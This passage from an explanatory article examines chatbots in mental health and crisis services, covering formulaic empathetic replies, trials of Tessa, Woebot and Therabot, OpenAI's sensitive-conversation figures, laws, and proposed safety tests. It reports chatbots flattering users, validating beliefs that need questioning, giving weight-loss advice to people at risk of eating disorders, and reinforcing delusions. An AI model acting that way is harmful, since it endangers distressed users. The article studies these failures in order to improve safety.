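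A template is also a poor guide to whether a reply is empty. A reply that offered the widow sympathy, a paraphrase of her loss, reassurance that anyone would struggle to sleep, and advice to keep a regular bedtime would give the string XPVA. Replacing the bedtime advice with "Please ring your doctor today about the tablets" would give the same string, but only the second reply responds to the danger. The risk is that models validate people near the start of a reply whatever they have written, even if it is a belief that needs questioning. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity to context may help explain why the same models flatter their users.

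### Replies that people prefer to a professional's

Some researchers have found that generated replies have benefits beyond higher empathy ratings. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) collected advice from 604 members of the public, 216 mental health professionals and four language models for people who had received abusive comments online. They then asked 431 other people to imagine receiving one of the comments and read three replies to it, one each from GPT-4o, a professional and a member of the public. On seven-point scales, the readers felt more heard after GPT-4o's reply (5.43) than after the professional's (4.15) or the lay person's (4.39). They also felt more able to cope (5.45, against 3.83 and 3.96).

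The advantage remained when the researchers controlled for reply length, and among the 239 readers who had suffered online harassment. The language models' replies are hard to dismiss as empty, since they offered an average of 5.6 ways of coping, compared with 1.3 in the replies people wrote.

The comparison still favours the models in some respects. The professionals answered a stranger in writing, without the questions and the relationship their work depends on. The measure of coping included whether the reply helped the reader make a plan, which favours replies that list options. About 65% of the models' suggestions involved acting on the problem, for example by reporting or confronting the harasser, while 56% of the professionals' involved avoiding it, for example by ignoring or blocking the person. The readers only imagined the abuse, so they could not find out which advice would have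 left them better off.

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) used language models to teach people to comfort others. Each of 968 Americans held three short conversations with a model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a relative. Some received feedback from an AI coach after each of the first two conversations, and 21.6% of them improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those who received no feedback. The coach mostly urged them to acknowledge feelings, ask questions and stop giving unrequested advice.

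The participants did not start to sound like the coach. For each message, the researchers found the most similar one by another participant in the same situation and scored how much the two differed, so a higher score means a more distinctive message. People's conversations averaged between 0.35 and 0.49, while those in which GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models played the supporter averaged between 0.18 and 0.20. The opening of the template described by Gueorguieva and colleagues became no more common after coaching.

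This shows that people can learn to comfort others better without becoming uniform, so skill at comforting doesn't fully explain why models' replies are so alike. But the best human conversations in the experiment were less distinctive (0.35 to 0.38) than typical ones (0.44), so good comfort does seem to be somewhat more uniform. Language models played all the people being comforted, and the study measured participants' skill immediately after practice, so it isn't yet known whether a grieving friend would have noticed the improvement.

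### Whether comfort by formula is empty

People have long comforted one another with set phrases. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 13 of the human-written messages read "I am so sorry to hear that" and another 13 read "I'm sorry to hear that". People say this to a bereaved person to acknowledge the loss, and a familiar phrase does that well. By Grice's standard it doesn't need to say more, because acknowledgement requires little information. Someone who feels heard after a formulaic reply has benefited from it.

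The case for calling the formula empty rests on what it means from a friend, which is that the friend has taken in the news and will act on it, by telephoning the next day or asking about the tablets. A model can produce the phrase whether or not the rest of its reply responds to what the person wrote. The comfort may also fade with repetition, since Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern only after several conversations. The dispute is therefore partly factual, because both sides could accept that the first such reply comforts and still disagree about whether the fiftieth does, or whether the comfort leads anyone to seek the help they need.

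Ratings of single replies can't show how those replies affect people in distress. The rater sees one reply, is usually not the person in trouble, and may miss an endorsement or an ignored disclosure for the same reasons the user would. The better test is how the user is doing weeks later, and the results so far are mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured loneliness daily for a week and found that people were less lonely just after talking to a chatbot than just before. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant difference in loneliness over three weeks between people who talked to a chatbot and people who played word games. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that loneliness fell faster over a semester among students given a well-being app than among those without it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained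 AI companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people.

All of these studies concern having a chatbot or using it more, and none isolates the wording of its replies. To test the template itself, researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of one assistant. Both would be equally warm, but one would follow the template and the other would have to respond to the most important thing in each message. Users would rate the replies as they went. A month or two later, the researchers would measure distress, loneliness and contact with other people, and check how many of the users who had disclosed something urgent had since told a doctor, a relative or a friend. If the two groups fared equally well, the template would be harmless, even if repetitive. If the ratings were equal but the template group fared worse, the high ratings in today's studies would be a poor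 guide to whether the replies help people.

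## Whether generated replies should be used in mental health and crisis services

Services for people in distress are choosing chatbots now, before anyone has run trials that compare different kinds of reply and follow users for months. Even people who have built such chatbots disagree about what role the chatbots should have.

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist, helped lead the team that built Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she explains that her team used only replies written in advance by experts because "A.I. isn't ready for this population".

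Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a generative therapy chatbot called Therabot, accept generated replies if clinicians supervise them. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, Jacobson says that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Heinz says that no generative system is ready to work "fully autonomously" in mental health, because patients can say anything to it "and it can say anything back". Jacobson also worked on Tessa, so he has helped build both kinds of chatbot.

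Others would keep chatbots out of certain roles, especially crisis support. Joe Braidwood co-founded Yara AI, a therapy platform that launched in 2024, and shut it down the next year. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) reports that he wrote that AI is dangerous, not just inadequate, when someone in crisis turns to it. Alison Darcy, who founded the scripted therapy chatbot Woebot, likewise told KQED that it was not suitable as a crisis service.

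### Scripted replies and the messages nobody expected

Suppose the widow who has stopped taking her heart tablets writes to a scripted chatbot. The program sorts her message into one of several branches and sends the reply its writers prepared for that branch. If the writers foresaw a message about missed medicine, she gets advice that a clinician has checked. If they didn't, she gets the default reply, which is deliberately generic because it has to suit almost any message.

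Experts can read every reply in a chatbot's script, but they can't read every user message those replies might follow. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviews 52,129 comments that 2,409 people sent to Tessa, a scripted chatbot, between September 2019 and May 2020. When Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves, one replied that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" It also praised a user who said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight.

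*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites the first of these replies as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since it used an algorithm to detect the tone of messages. The reply is weak evidence for this, because Chan and colleagues list tone detection among their remedies. A person had written the reply in advance for anyone who answered the question.

Scripts are easy to repair because one correction changes the reply for every later user. Chan and colleagues rewrote the replies that had caused trouble in the chatbot Tessa and used tone detection to choose between prewritten replies. They found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of comments after 10 March 2020. Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months. But the changes also made Tessa's replies less specific, because the team replaced much of the praise with neutral statements that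 would be harmless after any answer.

If a widow writes about her tablets, a generative chatbot would probably mention them, because it composes a reply to whatever she writes. But nobody can approve that reply beforehand, and tests can only sample what the model might say. Correcting one bad reply doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid a similar one later.

### Chirpy Cardinal, a documented hybrid

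A hybrid system lets a model write some of the replies and scripts the rest. A well-documented example is Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot built at Stanford for an Amazon competition and described in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020). It was designed for casual conversation with users of Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. It was not a mental health service, but one part of it invited people to talk about their feelings.

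Much of the system consisted of "treelets", small units that each handle one turn. A treelet sorts the user's words into a branch, produces the reply for that branch and names the treelet that takes over next. The part that discussed feelings worked differently:

1. It opened with a handwritten question, such as how the user was feeling.
2. GPT-2, fine-tuned on conversations in which a listener responds to someone's emotional experience, then wrote 20 candidate replies by nucleus sampling.
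3. If at least a third of the candidates contained a question, the system generally sent one of those, to keep the conversation going.
4. Otherwise it sent a reply without a question and ended the discussion, and another part of the system took over.

The model wrote an average of 2.75 turns per discussion before the script resumed. Paranjape and colleagues kept these stretches short because most conversations with the model became incoherent after a few turns. It generated questions the user had already answered and mixed up its own earlier statements with the user's.

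The GPT-2 model also gave bland replies that did not move the conversation forward when users wrote short messages such as "okay", "i don't know" or "nothing", probably because its training conversations contained much longer messages. A distressed person may well write messages like these, so the model was weakest on messages that a support service would need it to handle well. Current models are far stronger than GPT-2, but a service should still test them on short messages.

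Users wrote least when the chatbot's handwritten question simply asked how they were, and more when it mentioned feelings first. For negative feelings, saying that many people had been feeling down drew longer answers than saying that the chatbot itself felt down. A mental health service could therefore encourage people to open up without pretending that its software has moods. Answer length was the only measure of disclosure, though, and a long answer isn't always candid.

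Limiting the model to part of a scripted conversation doesn't make its replies safe either. A generated sentence can be harmful even between two approved questions, so a hybrid system produces fewer unvetted replies, but they still need checking. Commercial products have nonetheless moved toward hybrids. According to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, the chatbot Wysa began with rules and now combines them with generated text, and Youper also mixes the two.

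### How Tessa began to write its own replies

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered the chatbot Tessa to the public, and a company called Cass ran it. Tessa originally followed scripts, but in 2022 Cass added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had herself had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. It soon gave her advice on cutting calories and losing weight, which can encourage the illness Tessa was meant to prevent. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots.

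NEDA and Cass dispute who approved the change. Cass's chief executive told Michigan Public that the contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, denied that, and said in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". She also said, in a report in the AI Incident Database, that nothing similar had come up among Tessa's 5,289 users. But NEDA had received a complaint in October 2022 that Tessa had urged someone to choose "healthy" snacks. Cass attributed that advice to a prewritten script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it.

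This is one badly managed change, so it isn't evidence of how often generative chatbots fail. For anyone who favours approved scripts, it shows that approval covers only the version the experts saw. The failure also came while NEDA was closing the human helpline it had run for more than 20 years. Thompson later said that the closure and the chatbot were separate decisions and that Tessa was never meant to offer the same human connection, but the charity was promoting the chatbot as people lost the helpline.

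### Trial results for Woebot and Therabot

Woebot, which launched in 2017, used scripts to teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning one's negative thoughts. In its first randomised trial, students used it for two weeks while a control group received only information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports a moderate difference in depression, about 0.44 standard deviations, and no significant difference in anxiety.

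Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for medical devices. The FDA had also given developers no guidance on testing products that use language models. The closure is therefore poor evidence against scripted replies, although customers' growing preference for generative chatbots may have contributed to it.

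The main evidence for supervised generation is a trial of the chatbot Therabot, reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025). Of the 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder who took part, 106 received the chatbot and 104 went on a waiting list. The chatbot group received daily prompts for four weeks, during which they used Therabot for about six hours on average. They could keep using it for another four weeks.

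Symptoms of all three conditions fell more in the chatbot group at both four and eight weeks. According to The Mental Elf, a blog that reviews mental health research, average depression scores on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 fell by 6.13 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is a little over half a standard deviation of the changes. Dartmouth emphasises a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms among users, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. At four weeks, people on the waiting list had improved by over two-fifths as much as those with the chatbot.

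According to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*, a person monitored every interaction in the trial and stepped in when a reply was harmful or not based on evidence. The trial therefore did not compare a chatbot alone with no chatbot. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. Users sent roughly 27,000 messages, so staff stepped in about once per 1,000 messages, but about once for every four people who had the chatbot.

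Reading transcripts later takes little effort, as Tessa's reviewers found, but supervision of this kind needs someone who can respond at once. Therabot's users wrote more at times when people tend to feel unwell, such as the middle of the night. A service that copies Therabot without night staff would be using an untested system.

The eating disorder result is also limited, because the trial concerned prevention. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that the participants were at high risk but had no established disorder.

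Neither trial shows that the benefit lasts. APsA's review *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* reports pooled effects on depression of 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations that were no longer statistically significant three months later. Waiting lists are also a weak comparison, because people on them know they are getting nothing. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a pilot that randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The ChatGPT group is needed to separate the benefit of a therapeutic chatbot from the benefit of having any chatbot to talk to.

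### Distress in conversations with general assistants

Many people in distress never reach a mental health service and write to a general assistant instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often this happens and scores an updated GPT-5 against the version released two months earlier, using over 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. Clinicians separately compared the update with the older GPT-4o.

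| Signs in the conversation | Users in a given week | Acceptable replies, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

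OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over one billion. If the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent has not changed, it amounts to about 1.5 million people a week.

The improvements are probably real, since clinicians and automatic graders both found them, but their size is uncertain. OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model to follow them and then measured how well it did. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

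Outside evaluators have since found large improvements. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of models and users in crisis. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining faults arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves. The consumer apps showed banners pointing to sources of help, but were otherwise not generally safer than the same models without the app.

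Other tests also favour current models. *K-Bench* (2026) found that they can do "remarkably well" in simulated high-risk conversations of up to 20 turns, where the danger emerges gradually. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scored 20 models on 610 mental health conversations and found the leading ones statistically tied. A service therefore gains little by choosing the top-ranked model over the other leading ones, and should focus more on the system around the model.

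### Getting a person involved

A user who gets a good reply may still confide in no one but the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died. When a reply names a helpline, the user still has to contact it and may be unable to.

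General assistants struggle to pass conversations about suicide to staff because these conversations are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in a million. If a hypothetical detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, it would flag 450 real cases and 9,995 false ones, so only 4% of the alerts would be real. In a crisis service where one message in five shows such signs, 96% of the same detector's alerts would be real. Human review is therefore much more practical in a dedicated service than across a general assistant.

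OpenAI's practice reflects this difficulty, along with concerns about privacy. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that its staff review conversations in which a user plans to harm others and may contact the police, but that it does not refer cases of self-harm to them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that cannot keep up. Alerts to families also failed in a test reported by Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. The same month, the charity Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

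Scripted services can avoid promising what they can't deliver. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes ED ESSI, a chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Because the chatbot can't alert anyone, it tells users beforehand that it is neither a person nor a crisis service. When it detects risk, it gives them crisis contacts or ends the session.

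### The law in late 2026

U.S. states have regulated therapy chatbots and companion chatbots separately. In 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may use it for support tasks. Nevada barred companies from presenting AI as a mental health care provider, and Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Fortune (2025) reported that developers, policymakers and mental health advocates considered this patchwork of laws too weak to protect users.

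New York and California passed laws in 2025 that require companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also lets people injured by a violation sue the operator, and from July 2027 it will require operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services. These counts won't measure whether the right users were referred or whether anyone followed up. A better check is clearly needed, because *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026) cites a test in which none of 29 mental health chatbots met the full standard for responding to a crisis. Moen's company makes its own app, so it has an interest in the comparison.

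The FDA regulates software according to its intended use, so a chatbot whose maker claims it treats depression is a medical device, while one that offers general wellness support mostly escapes review. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any such device. Makers therefore have a reason to avoid medical claims, even if their users are just as ill. According to Aguilar, Darcy's team is building something that will avoid FDA oversight.

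European law draws a similar line. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act of 2024 goes further. It requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, and it bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Neither law requires anyone to test whether a wellness chatbot gives good advice about medication.

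The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Character.AI has also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

### What a service should show before release

None of these laws sets a pass mark for replies, so a service that wants to use a chatbot has to set its own. It should do this before testing the chatbot, and give its trained staff the same test, since even therapists don't reply perfectly.

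To test whether a chatbot's replies are specific, clinicians write pairs of messages that differ in one important fact, such as whether a widow is still taking her tablets. The chatbot answers one message from each pair. Judges then see the reply with both messages and guess which one it answers. If the replies are generic, the judges guess correctly about half the time. Because a specific reply can still be wrong, other clinicians rate whether it handles the fact safely. Many of the messages should be as short as "i don't know".

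To check consistency, testers ask the same urgent question in different words at the start of a conversation, after 20 turns and again days later, while the simulated user grows more upset. Clinicians count the pairs of answers that conflict when no new fact justifies the change. The test spans several days because risk rarely appears at a single moment, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues.

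To test escalation, staff pose as users in danger, day and night, and record how often a person takes over from the chatbot and how long that takes. They also count false alarms, because too many will exhaust the staff who answer them. A service without staff on call should test whether its chatbot tells users so at the start and directs them to a helpline that is open.

A test in which a chatbot never fails is stronger evidence of safety when it includes more conversations. If the chatbot fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. After 300 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%, or 100 failures among 10,000 people in danger. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

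Simulated users may not write as real ones do, and *Beyond Simulations* identifies this weakness in most existing safety tests. Release should therefore begin with a small group whose conversations clinicians read as they happen. The service should randomly assign some people to its existing help and compare how the two groups are doing weeks later. It should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model or the software around it, and the contract should require the supplier to announce any such change beforehand.
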